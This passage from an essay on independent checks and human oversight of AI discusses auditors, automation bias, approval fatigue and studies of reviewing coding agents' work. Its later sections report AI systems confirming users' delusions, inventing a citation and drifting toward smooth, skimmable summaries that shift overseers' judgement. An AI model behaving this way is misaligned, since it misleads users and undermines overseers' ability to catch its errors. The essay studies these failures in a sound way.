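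By contrast, the study found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 made employees more likely to come forward. The figures are old, and since 2010 the SEC has also been able to pay rewards in other industries, so employees may now reveal a larger share.

The study starts from frauds that came to light, so it can't be used to count the employees who noticed a fraud and said nothing. The gap between healthcare and other industries suggests that many did. Unless fraud is much easier to see in a hospital than in a bank, employees elsewhere probably discover it about as often and know just as well that it is wrong. If so, their reflection fails as a check because they don't act on it, without a manager having to overrule them.

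## What makes an institutional check independent

An employee may understand a fraud and still keep quiet about it. Organisations try to compensate by adding a second reviewer, an auditor or an inspector. Several people can deal with more kinds of fault than one, and someone who doesn't depend on the organisation can report what she finds at less risk to herself. But ten reviewers with the same training and the same employer may achieve little more than one.

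### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, worked out how many different responses a controller needs. He published the result as the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose the scoring program in the benefits office sometimes sets a monthly payment €50, €100 or €150 too low. The officer can see the size of each error, but her software allows her only two responses.

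| Payment the program proposes | If the officer leaves it | If she adds €100 |
|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | €100 too high |
| €50 too low | €50 too low | €50 too high |
| €100 too low | €100 too low | correct |
| €150 too low | €150 too low | €50 too low |

Each outcome appears at most once in a column, so with two columns the officer can get the same outcome in at most two of the four rows. She therefore gets at least 4 ÷ 2 = 2 different outcomes. One of her best plans is to add €100 only in the last two rows, which makes two payments correct and leaves two €50 short. This illustrates Ashby's principle that "only variety can destroy variety", since she would need four responses to get all four payments right.

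Variety here means the number of different possibilities, which engineers usually count in logarithms. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general formula

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the responses and V(E) that of the outcomes. K stands for buffering, which is anything that absorbs disturbances without a response. In the table, four disturbances are 2 bits, two responses are 1 bit and K is zero, so at least 1 bit of variety remains, or two outcomes. The agency could add a buffer by letting families keep their old payment for a month after any change in the records. Errors that somebody corrected within the month would then never reach a family.

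A colleague who can make other corrections would help the officer, and so would a tool that lets her enter any amount. Telling her to think harder wouldn't help. The agency could also simplify the task by deciding that €50 either way doesn't matter. "Correct" and "€50 too low" would then count as the same outcome, and her two responses would be enough.

Ashby advised anyone studying a very large system to give up trying to know the whole and look for partial knowledge that is enough for a practical purpose, as a bridge builder ignores the atoms in a girder. But simplifying discards information, and an observer who merges two states can't recover the difference between them by merging more. If the agency records families who left before the bailiffs came as "housed", nobody can later use its table to count them.

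Principia Cybernetica Web rejects the common version of the law of requisite variety, which says that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Its counterexample is a bacterium, which can only change how often it moves at random, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as a general truth may overlook good options.

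One such option is a response that deals with many faults at once. Ashby's reasoning assumes that each response has different results for different disturbances, but some responses have the same result for many disturbances. A minister could have ended all of Robodebt's false demands with a single order to stop averaging, whatever caused the error in each case. Stopping a whole programme also stops whatever it does well, so an agency can't use this response every day.

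Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* adds that a controller has to know which response fits which disturbance. Ashby's officer wants to get the payments right, but an organisation can't assume that its own officers do.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their errors are independent, so that a fault the first misses is no harder than any other for the second to find, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faults get past both. If they always miss the same faults, 20% get past both, and the second reviewer finds nothing that the first missed.

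Most pairs of reviewers fall somewhere in between. Suppose neither reviewer can recognise 15% of all faults because both learned the job from the same manual. Each independently misses about 6% of the remaining faults, so each still misses 20% overall.

| Number of reviewers | Faults all of them miss if errors are independent | Faults all of them miss with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
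| 2 | 4% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 15.0% |

These figures are invented, but they show why an agency can't judge a team by its members' individual records. Every reviewer in the table misses 20% of the faults, whether or not the errors are independent. The agency would have to find out which faults each reviewer misses, for example by planting known faults in the files.

Reviewers can also miss the same faults because they have the same incentives. Carbon credits are an example. A company can buy them to offset its emissions, and the money is supposed to pay for a project that reduces emissions elsewhere. Verra, the largest registry in the voluntary market, issues credits after an auditor checks the project. The project's developer normally hires that auditor.

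In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025), Giles and Coglianese doubt that such audits can make credits reliable. They examined 95 projects that other researchers had already found to exaggerate their benefits. According to the news site Drilled, these projects had gone through 305 audits, involving 21 of the 33 auditors Verra had approved, and Verra's own staff had also reviewed them. Cynthia Giles counted over a hundred judgements in one audit, so an auditor has plenty of room to be generous. In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), she points out that "everybody has the same interest", because developers, auditors, registries and buyers all benefit from more credits.

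Verra objects in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers chose the 95 projects, out of the 2,485 it had registered, because they knew these were bad. That is fair, and it means the study can't be used to estimate how often audits fail. But the objection doesn't explain why an average of three audits per project failed to fix the problems in these 95.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed whom auditors depended on. Since 1996 the state's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly report from a certified auditor, who is supposed to visit three times and measure what comes out of the chimneys and drains. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit cost about 24,000 rupees on average, but proper measurements at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors probably weren't taking all of them.

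Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution board. It covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

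- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, and nothing from the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to the colleges' readings, and less if they hadn't.

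The colleges also re-checked some plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings at these plants as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but the colleges found 59%. Almost three quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, low enough to look legal but not so low as to look suspicious.

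Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more violations at plants under the new system. The reform therefore didn't work just by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% reduction. It came mainly from less water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The board kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so plants closer to it had less to fear from a truthful report. The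 size of the reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

The experiment doesn't show how much each part of the new system contributed, because the sample was too small to test the parts separately and every plant in the new system got all of them. Auditors began reporting noticeably more pollution when the bonus for accuracy started, but it started for all of them at once, so something else that changed at that time might be responsible. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. If plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work, and without re-checks an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers.

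Gujarat's board approved the reform in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a body that funds evaluations of development projects. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. If auditors in Gujarat stayed honest because they were paid from a central pool, governments that copy only the random assignment may get weaker results.

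Even an honest report does no good if nobody acts on it. Before the experiment, manufacturers had gone to court to end the audits, complaining that the board had never acted on the reports. In 2010 the Gujarat High Court kept the scheme but ordered the board to follow up, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016). The old audits were ritual compliance, in which people carry out a procedure without trying to achieve its purpose. The national scheme could become ritual compliance too. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant.

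### Who guards the guardians?

The engineering colleges checked the auditors, but someone might need to check the colleges too. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors. The Roman poet Juvenal raised this problem when he asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife, and the problem repeats without end if every guard needs another guard.

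In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) answers that guards can watch one another in a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3.

The circle of guards works only if watching a guard makes him honest, as Hurwicz says. Each guard must be able to see what the next one does and punish him for stealing, and must gain more from punishing him than from taking a share. If the three guards agree to split the treasure, each is still watched, but nobody reports the theft.

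Wolpert's limit on mutual inference means that the guards can't all be certain of one another's conclusions, but they can still deter cheating by catching it often enough to make it unprofitable on average. If a guard would gain €100 from a bribe and lose €1,000 if caught, taking the bribe loses money on average when the chance of getting caught is above one in ten.

Hurwicz also thinks that some guards, whom he calls "intervenors", are honest by conviction and have enough power or standing to restrain the others. Where there are none, voters can remove a corrupt official in free elections, and self-interest may lead other officials to act against corruption. He describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Judicial officials outside this chain set up a sting and had the culprits arrested, which helped the officials' own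 careers. But he accepts that some rules can't be enforced in a particular society, and suggests Prohibition in the United States as an example.

James Madison also relied on self-interest in *Federalist* 51 (1788), an essay defending the proposed American constitution. He wanted officials in each branch of government to have the means and a personal motive to resist the other branches. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He also wanted them to depend as little as possible on the other branches for their pay, much as the Gujarat auditors no longer depended on the plants.

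Madison's plan fails when officials in different branches have the same ambitions. A member of Congress who needs the president's supporters to win re-election has little reason to resist the president. Regulators can also come to serve the industry they are supposed to control, which economists call capture. In 2010 the inspector general of the US Interior Department reported on an office in Louisiana that inspected offshore oil platforms. Its staff had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets from oil companies. One inspector had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there, and found no violations.

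### Criticism among scientists

Scientists check one another's work too, and the American philosopher Helen Longino has tried to explain when this succeeds. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) she argues that objectivity belongs to communities more than to individuals, because people seldom notice an assumption that everyone around them shares. For example, anthropologists who assumed that men's hunting drove human evolution interpreted ancient chipped stones as hunting tools. Others, who thought women's gathering mattered more, saw the same stones as tools for digging up and preparing plants, and each group could point out what the other had assumed.

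Longino thinks a community needs four things for criticism to work:

- recognised places to publish criticism, such as journals and conferences;
- uptake, meaning that people change their views in response to good criticism and don't merely put up with it;
- public standards that critics and their opponents can both appeal to;
- "tempered equality" of intellectual authority, so that power doesn't decide whose arguments count, although expertise may.

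A field can appear to meet these norms while its members keep making the same mistakes. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published the results of repeating 100 psychology studies from leading journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeats did. A failed repeat doesn't prove that the original was wrong, but chance alone can hardly explain so many failures. Many of the psychologists who reviewed the original papers before publication had learned the same methods as the researchers and worked in a field that rewarded striking findings, so they were likely to miss the same errors.

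Psychologists did most to expose the problem, which supports Longino's confidence in communities. Some of them, though, had been publishing warnings about small samples and weak statistics since the 1960s. Psychology had places for criticism all along, but it lacked uptake for half a century.

### Changing the aim as well as the method

Organisations can also respond to criticism without fixing the main fault. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how people learn at work, explained this in *Organizational Learning* (1978) by comparing organisations to a thermostat. A thermostat set to 20°C corrects the temperature whenever the room gets colder, but it can't test whether 20°C is the right setting. Argyris and Schön called this kind of correction single-loop learning. In double-loop learning, an organisation also revises its aims and assumptions.

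A benefits agency that reorganises its desks so officers can finish forty files a day is doing single-loop learning. If it asks whether the number of files is a sensible target, it has begun double-loop learning. Gujarat's pollution board made a similar change. For years it had required plants to submit reports, and after the experiment it also tried to make sure the reports were true.

Argyris found that double-loop learning is rare because people at work avoid questions that might embarrass someone, and avoid mentioning that they are doing so. He called these habits defensive routines. The agency's managers would also be engaging in ritual compliance if they held a workshop on its aims and all praised openness, but avoided mentioning the forty files because the director chose that number.

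An organisation can also lower its standards, as NASA did through the normalisation of deviance. Somebody who doesn't benefit from the new standard therefore needs to compare it with the old one.

### Independent of what?

The auditors in Gujarat were as much a part of Indian society after the reform as before it. They had the same training and used the same instruments, and some also worked under the old system during the same months. The difference was that a plant under the new system could no longer choose its auditor or set the fee.

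A check is independent to the extent that the checker's information, incentives and errors do not come from the thing being checked. A checker can have one kind of independence without the others. The Ombudsman who investigated Robodebt did not work for the department but relied on its documents, and outside evaluators of AI can face the same difficulty. An employee who discovers a fraud has seen the evidence herself, but the people she would be accusing pay her salary.

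A benefits agency could borrow from both. Each month the appeals tribunal might pick fifty refusals at random and pay a reviewer to investigate them. She would phone the claimants and their employers instead of rereading the agency's records, and officers could tell her in confidence which kinds of case worried them. The agency's managers would have no say in her fee or in whether she got more work, and the tribunal could overturn any refusal she found wrong.

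The reviewer would have grown up in the same society as the officers and would share many of their ideas about what a deserving claimant looks like. She would probably miss what nearly everybody in that society misses. But she would not overlook a fault for fear of losing her job if she reported it.

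## Whether people can supervise AI systems in practice

A reviewer chosen and paid by the appeals tribunal could investigate fifty refusals a month. But the benefits officer decides forty claims a day, and for nearly all of them she is the only person who looks at the scoring program's recommendation. Even if she had more time and an understanding supervisor, she would get less practice at noticing the program's mistakes as it became more reliable.

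### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about people who run industrial plants and fly aircraft. Engineers tended to see human operators as unreliable and wanted to replace them. But they could automate only the tasks they understood well enough, and they left the rest to the operator. Someone also had to watch the machinery and take over when it failed. Bainbridge gave several reasons why people would do this badly:

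1. Taking over requires skill, and people lose skills they don't use.
2. It also requires knowing what the plant has been doing, which operators learn mainly by controlling it themselves.
3. Machines tend to fail when conditions are unusual, so the person who takes over needs more skill than before.
4. Until then, the job consists of watching. Even motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it.

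She added that automated plants were benefiting from operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack this experience. She suggested letting operators take manual control for part of each shift, or practise on simulators, though simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults.

In June 2009 the speed sensors of an Air France airliner iced over above the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had never practised in the air. They stalled the aircraft without recognising the stall, and less than five minutes later it hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

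An officer who assessed claims for ten years before the scoring program arrived may lose the ability to assess them without it, much as operators who had once run their plants by hand could lose that skill. A recruit who has never seen a claim without a score hasn't developed that ability in the first place.

### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists distinguish automation bias from complacency. Automation bias can lead the officer to accept a score without checking it, while complacency means monitoring a machine less closely because it has usually worked.

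Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulation. Some students had a computer aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. They knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right. When the aid missed a problem, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time.

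Complacency can be reasonable, because checking a good machine as closely as a bad one would waste effort. Claimants can even end up better off while the officer becomes a much worse check. Suppose, with invented figures, that she reads 10,000 files a year and the program gets 1 in 100 of them wrong. If she catches 80% of the errors, 20 get through. Engineers then improve the program so that it gets only 1 in 1,000 wrong. She now meets an error less than once a month, grows complacent and catches only 30%, so 7 get through.

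The officer's lower catch rate becomes a problem when something changes. If a fault in a new database makes the program wrong in 5% of the files, it will make 500 errors a year. She will miss 350 of them, compared with 100 at her old rate, unless she notices the change.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules for "high-risk" systems, which include programs that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for benefits. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires companies to supply these systems in such a way that the people overseeing them can:

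- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

The first three mostly concern detecting a fault, and the last two concern acting on it. The article also sets a standard for judging, which is that oversight should aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The agency can't rewrite that standard to suit its budget. Another article makes the agency responsible for choosing overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

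None of the five abilities concerns how much time a person has, although one officer could have eleven minutes per file and another less than four, with the same screen and the same stop button. The requirement about automation bias is also less useful than it looks, because people may know about a bias and still not see it in themselves. A stop button is a poor way to handle a single doubtful file because it stops the whole system.

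Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it, partly because technical standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the group of uses that includes benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. If the agency's program is already running by 2 December 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly, the agency has until August 2030 to comply.

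### Ben Green's case against relying on overseers

Green (2021) surveyed forty-one oversight policies and concluded that people can't do what such policies require. He thinks the policies can therefore do harm by making flawed programs look safe and by letting vendors and agencies avoid responsibility because a person formally made the decision.

His earlier experiment with Yiling Chen supports the first part. They asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would be arrested again or miss their trial if released. People who saw an algorithm's prediction did better than people who didn't, but worse than the algorithm alone. They were also more likely to raise the algorithm's risk estimate when the defendant was black.

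In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. But when the people alone were more accurate than the AI alone, the combination tended to do better than either.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a program that scored how likely a child was to come to harm. A technical fault sometimes made the program show the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault and some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

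The hotline staff had talked to the caller and could look up the family's records, while Green and Chen's participants had only a short description of each defendant. This difference probably matters a great deal, because the staff had information the program lacked.

Green would keep human overseers, but he wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they propose. For example, an agency would have to find out how many planted errors its officers catch when they review forty files a day. If they caught only a few, the agency couldn't count their review as a safeguard. The public would then review and approve the plan through a democratic process.

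### Doctors who had got used to AI

A study of colonoscopies in Poland, published in 2025 by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that professionals lose skill after working with AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres introduced software that marks suspicious areas on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the software in the three months after.

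Each of the nineteen doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as a sign that expertise can erode even where safety depends on it. If the decline is real, the software had weakened the skills of the doctors who would have to notice its failures.

But this was an observational study, and other things may have changed between the two periods, such as the patients or the doctors' workload. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with the software, which is also below the earlier 28.4%. The software should have raised the rate, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the software to mark something, and they could presumably break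 that habit faster than they could regain a lost skill.

### Checking a coding agent's work

The officer receives one recommendation at a time, whereas an AI agent carries out a whole task, such as writing and testing software, and hands over the finished result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied how well people check such work.

They first interviewed twelve regular users of AI. Some had deliberately stopped checking work that didn't matter much. Others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped. One of them said that, when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

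Thirty-six people then each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made an automatic test fail, and in two it had a hidden defect that the test missed. The instructions warned everyone that the test covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. The table shows what they did.

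| How far the participant got | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a hidden defect | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the automatic test | 65 |
| Checked a specific risk in the task | 40 |
| Got a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Realised what the result meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects by less direct routes.)

Very few people skipped checking altogether, but far more ran checks that couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge revealed this. To find the defect, a participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero.

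Participants usually didn't know when they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a slightly better guide. The sixteen people who caught one hidden defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness almost a point higher, on average, for the one they caught. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks in which they caught the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8).

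The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This fits Bainbridge's argument, since people seem to need skill at the work itself to check it, and using agents doesn't give them that skill. One interviewee complained of getting "rusty" at coding after leaving it all to AI.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a hidden defect came straight after a task with a failed test, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so this is weak evidence at best. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three programs turned out. Some of that improvement may come from practice rather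 than feedback, and most overseers never get feedback on real mistakes.

The tasks were short, and the researchers had planted the defects. Success also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so an employer can't use the overall figure of 39% to predict how many defects its own programmers will miss.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask the user's permission before they take certain steps, such as deleting a file. But someone who gets dozens of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, starts to approve them without reading. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss this as "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. To review an agent properly, a user would have to follow its plan, reasoning, tool use and messages to other programs, which it produces faster than anyone can read. Studies have found that experienced developers take shortcuts instead, such as assuming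 that an agent will do what its plan says or that code must be correct if it passes the tests.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI damages the abilities people need to oversee it. They also warn of a feedback loop, because companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users will read the next ones even less closely. Systems trained this way may also affect what users believe. The benefits agency would have the same feedback loop if its engineers counted every recommendation the officer approved as correct.

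The paper argues from existing evidence, some of which is weak. It relies partly on developers' own accounts of losing concentration and on early research into brain activity during essay writing. It shows that the feedback loop could happen, but not that it is happening. Its case for approval fatigue is stronger because it agrees with decades of research on older machines.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people a document to evaluate, whereas an agent takes a long series of actions that the user has to follow as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as the agents change. The improvement in programmers who saw their mistakes suggests that people can adapt to some extent when they find out what they missed.

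### Designing the overseer's job

Researchers who are more hopeful than Green think oversight often fails because nobody has designed it as a job. Gaube and colleagues separate two layers. In the task layer, people and an AI system do the work, such as finding bleeding in a brain scan. In the oversight layer, people watch for risks in that work and intervene. The same person can have a role in both. A radiologist who uses the software to read scans also oversees it when she corrects its report.

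They divide the oversight layer further by what people oversee. Some people correct single outputs as they appear, others look for patterns across many cases and redesign the system, and others enforce laws and contracts. The benefits officer sees one file at a time, so if the program refuses slightly too many single parents, each refusal may look defensible to her. Only someone who compares thousands of them can detect the fault.

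Overseers can monitor an AI system effectively only if they have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene effectively, they must be able to act, and there must be an action that would help. Gaube and colleagues turned these conditions into a form for organisations to fill in, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared responsibility for oversight in a way that might lead each to leave it to the other. Nobody has yet tested whether organisations that use the form catch more errors.

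Experiments have tested whether interface design can make people think before they accept an AI's advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals using advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often, though still too often. They also liked these designs less, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. An agency that chose its software based on its officers' preferences might therefore pick the version that protects claimants least.

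Overseers' preferences matter because people do boring work badly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked twelve people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science to check an AI that had graded students' tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak, or to concentrate on students close to a grade boundary. Some liked to pick tests that were easy and pleasant to grade, which is unlikely to help the students whose answers the AI misunderstood.

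The participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI decides, a real contribution to make, and contact with other overseers. They sketched ideas for better screens on paper, and Faas and colleagues derived twelve recommendations from the workshops and from research on what makes work satisfying. The findings are a good guide to what overseers want, but the workshops didn't measure whether the designs help overseers find mistakes.

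Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, put more hope in education than in screens. They want schools and employers to teach people to pause, examine their motives and judge when to rely on AI. They don't test this approach, and an officer taught this way would still have only eleven minutes per file.

### What would help the benefits officer

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures for keeping overseers alert and skilled. Some would suit the benefits office, and the table adds others based on the officer's situation.

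| Measure | What would change for the officer | Ability it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided cases | She decides some claims each week without a score | Detecting |
| Planted errors | Some recommendations are deliberately wrong, and she learns afterwards which ones she missed | Detecting |
| Deciding first | She records her own decision before she sees the score | Detecting and judging |
| An outside standard | Her screen shows the conditions in the statute, which managers can't edit | Judging |
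| No rejection count | Her supervisor can't see how often she disagrees with the program | Taking effect |
| Power to pause | After several similar errors, she can suspend that kind of recommendation until an engineer responds | Taking effect |

Airports already plant errors, using software that adds pictures of guns and knives to X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards that the threat wasn't real. This gives screeners practice at spotting threats they might otherwise never see, and lets their employer measure how many they miss. Planting errors works only for faults that somebody has thought of. If nobody in the agency suspects that yearly income is a bad guide to fortnightly income, the agency won't plant an error of that kind.

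Measuring overseers also has drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues point out that it is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge performance. If the agency tracked how long the officer spent on each file, she could inflate her times by leaving files open while she did something else.

Most experiments on overseeing AI test whether people can detect errors, because researchers can plant an error and count who finds it. It's harder to recreate a supervisor who dislikes rejections. Colleen Taylor had no trouble detecting Robodebt's fault, but her department didn't listen, and a better screen wouldn't have changed that. In an office like hers, the measures in the last two rows of the table would probably help more than those in the first three.

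Research on oversight also tends to leave out the people affected by the decisions. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) criticizes it for concentrating on the professional who uses the system rather than on whether the person subject to the decision can question it. A claimant who has lost his job knows that the database is out of date before anyone in the agency does. If the agency sent him its record of his wages and gave him two weeks to correct it before refusing his claim, the officer would have his payslips when she made her decision.

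## When AI changes the people who oversee it

Payslips can show that a claimant no longer earns the wages on record, but they help him only if the officer still thinks it wrong to refuse him because of those wages. An overseer can understand an AI system's recommendation and approve what she would once have rejected, because her idea of a fair decision has changed. If the system helped to change that idea, she is no longer judging the system by an independent standard.

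Suppose claimants have to return a form every year, and the officer thinks it fair to stop a family's payments once the form is 28 days late. Engineers retrain the program each year to save as much money as it can without her overturning its recommendations. With invented figures, the feedback loop runs like this:

1. The officer doesn't argue over small differences, so she accepts any recommendation within four days of her own limit.
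2. The engineers' data reflect this, and after retraining the program recommends stopping payments at 24 days.
3. After a year of these files, 24 days seems less harsh to her. Her own limit moves halfway towards it, to 26.
4. The engineers take her approvals as evidence that the program is right. They retrain it on those approvals, and it moves to 22 days.

By the eighth year her limit is 14 days and the program stops payments at 10. She has never overturned a recommendation, so the agency's figures show perfect agreement throughout. She has also read every file, so more time wouldn't help. A colleague could discover the change by giving her some files from the first year and comparing her new decisions with her original ones. Anyone's values may drift over eight years, but the engineers' target pushes hers in one direction.

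Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot produced a similar loop in a laboratory in 2024. They asked people whether sets of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy on average. People answered "sad" slightly too often, about 53% of the time. A program trained on their answers chose "sad" about 65% of the time, and new participants who saw the program's answers became more likely to choose it too. The bias grew much less when people saw one another's answers instead. Nobody's values depend on such a task, but the experiment shows that a program can magnify a small human bias and make other people more biased.

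### What people ask of a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study outside the laboratory of how AI might change people's judgement. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

Researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, press her into ranking economic needs above the forest, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her view. These three cases correspond closely to the ways reflection can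 fail as a check: it can fail to detect a problem, to judge it, or to have an effect.

Researchers can't read a person's values from a single conversation, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had another Claude model rate this potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. The rating for beliefs was severe if the assistant confirmed a delusion or made up information, and the rating for values was severe if the user systematically handed over moral judgement, for instance by trusting only the AI's ethical guidance.

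| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
| The same, software development | below 1% |

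The ratings are rough. Over 95% of them came within one level of a human's rating, which is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed anyone who regretted following the advice but didn't return to say so.

The assistant distorted people's beliefs more often by agreeing emphatically with what they already suspected than by inventing facts, which it seldom did. For example, it agreed that relatives and intelligence services were following them, and they built on its agreement. On questions of value, nearly all the users had asked for the assistant's verdict, such as whether a partner was abusive or whether they themselves were in the wrong, and they accepted it.

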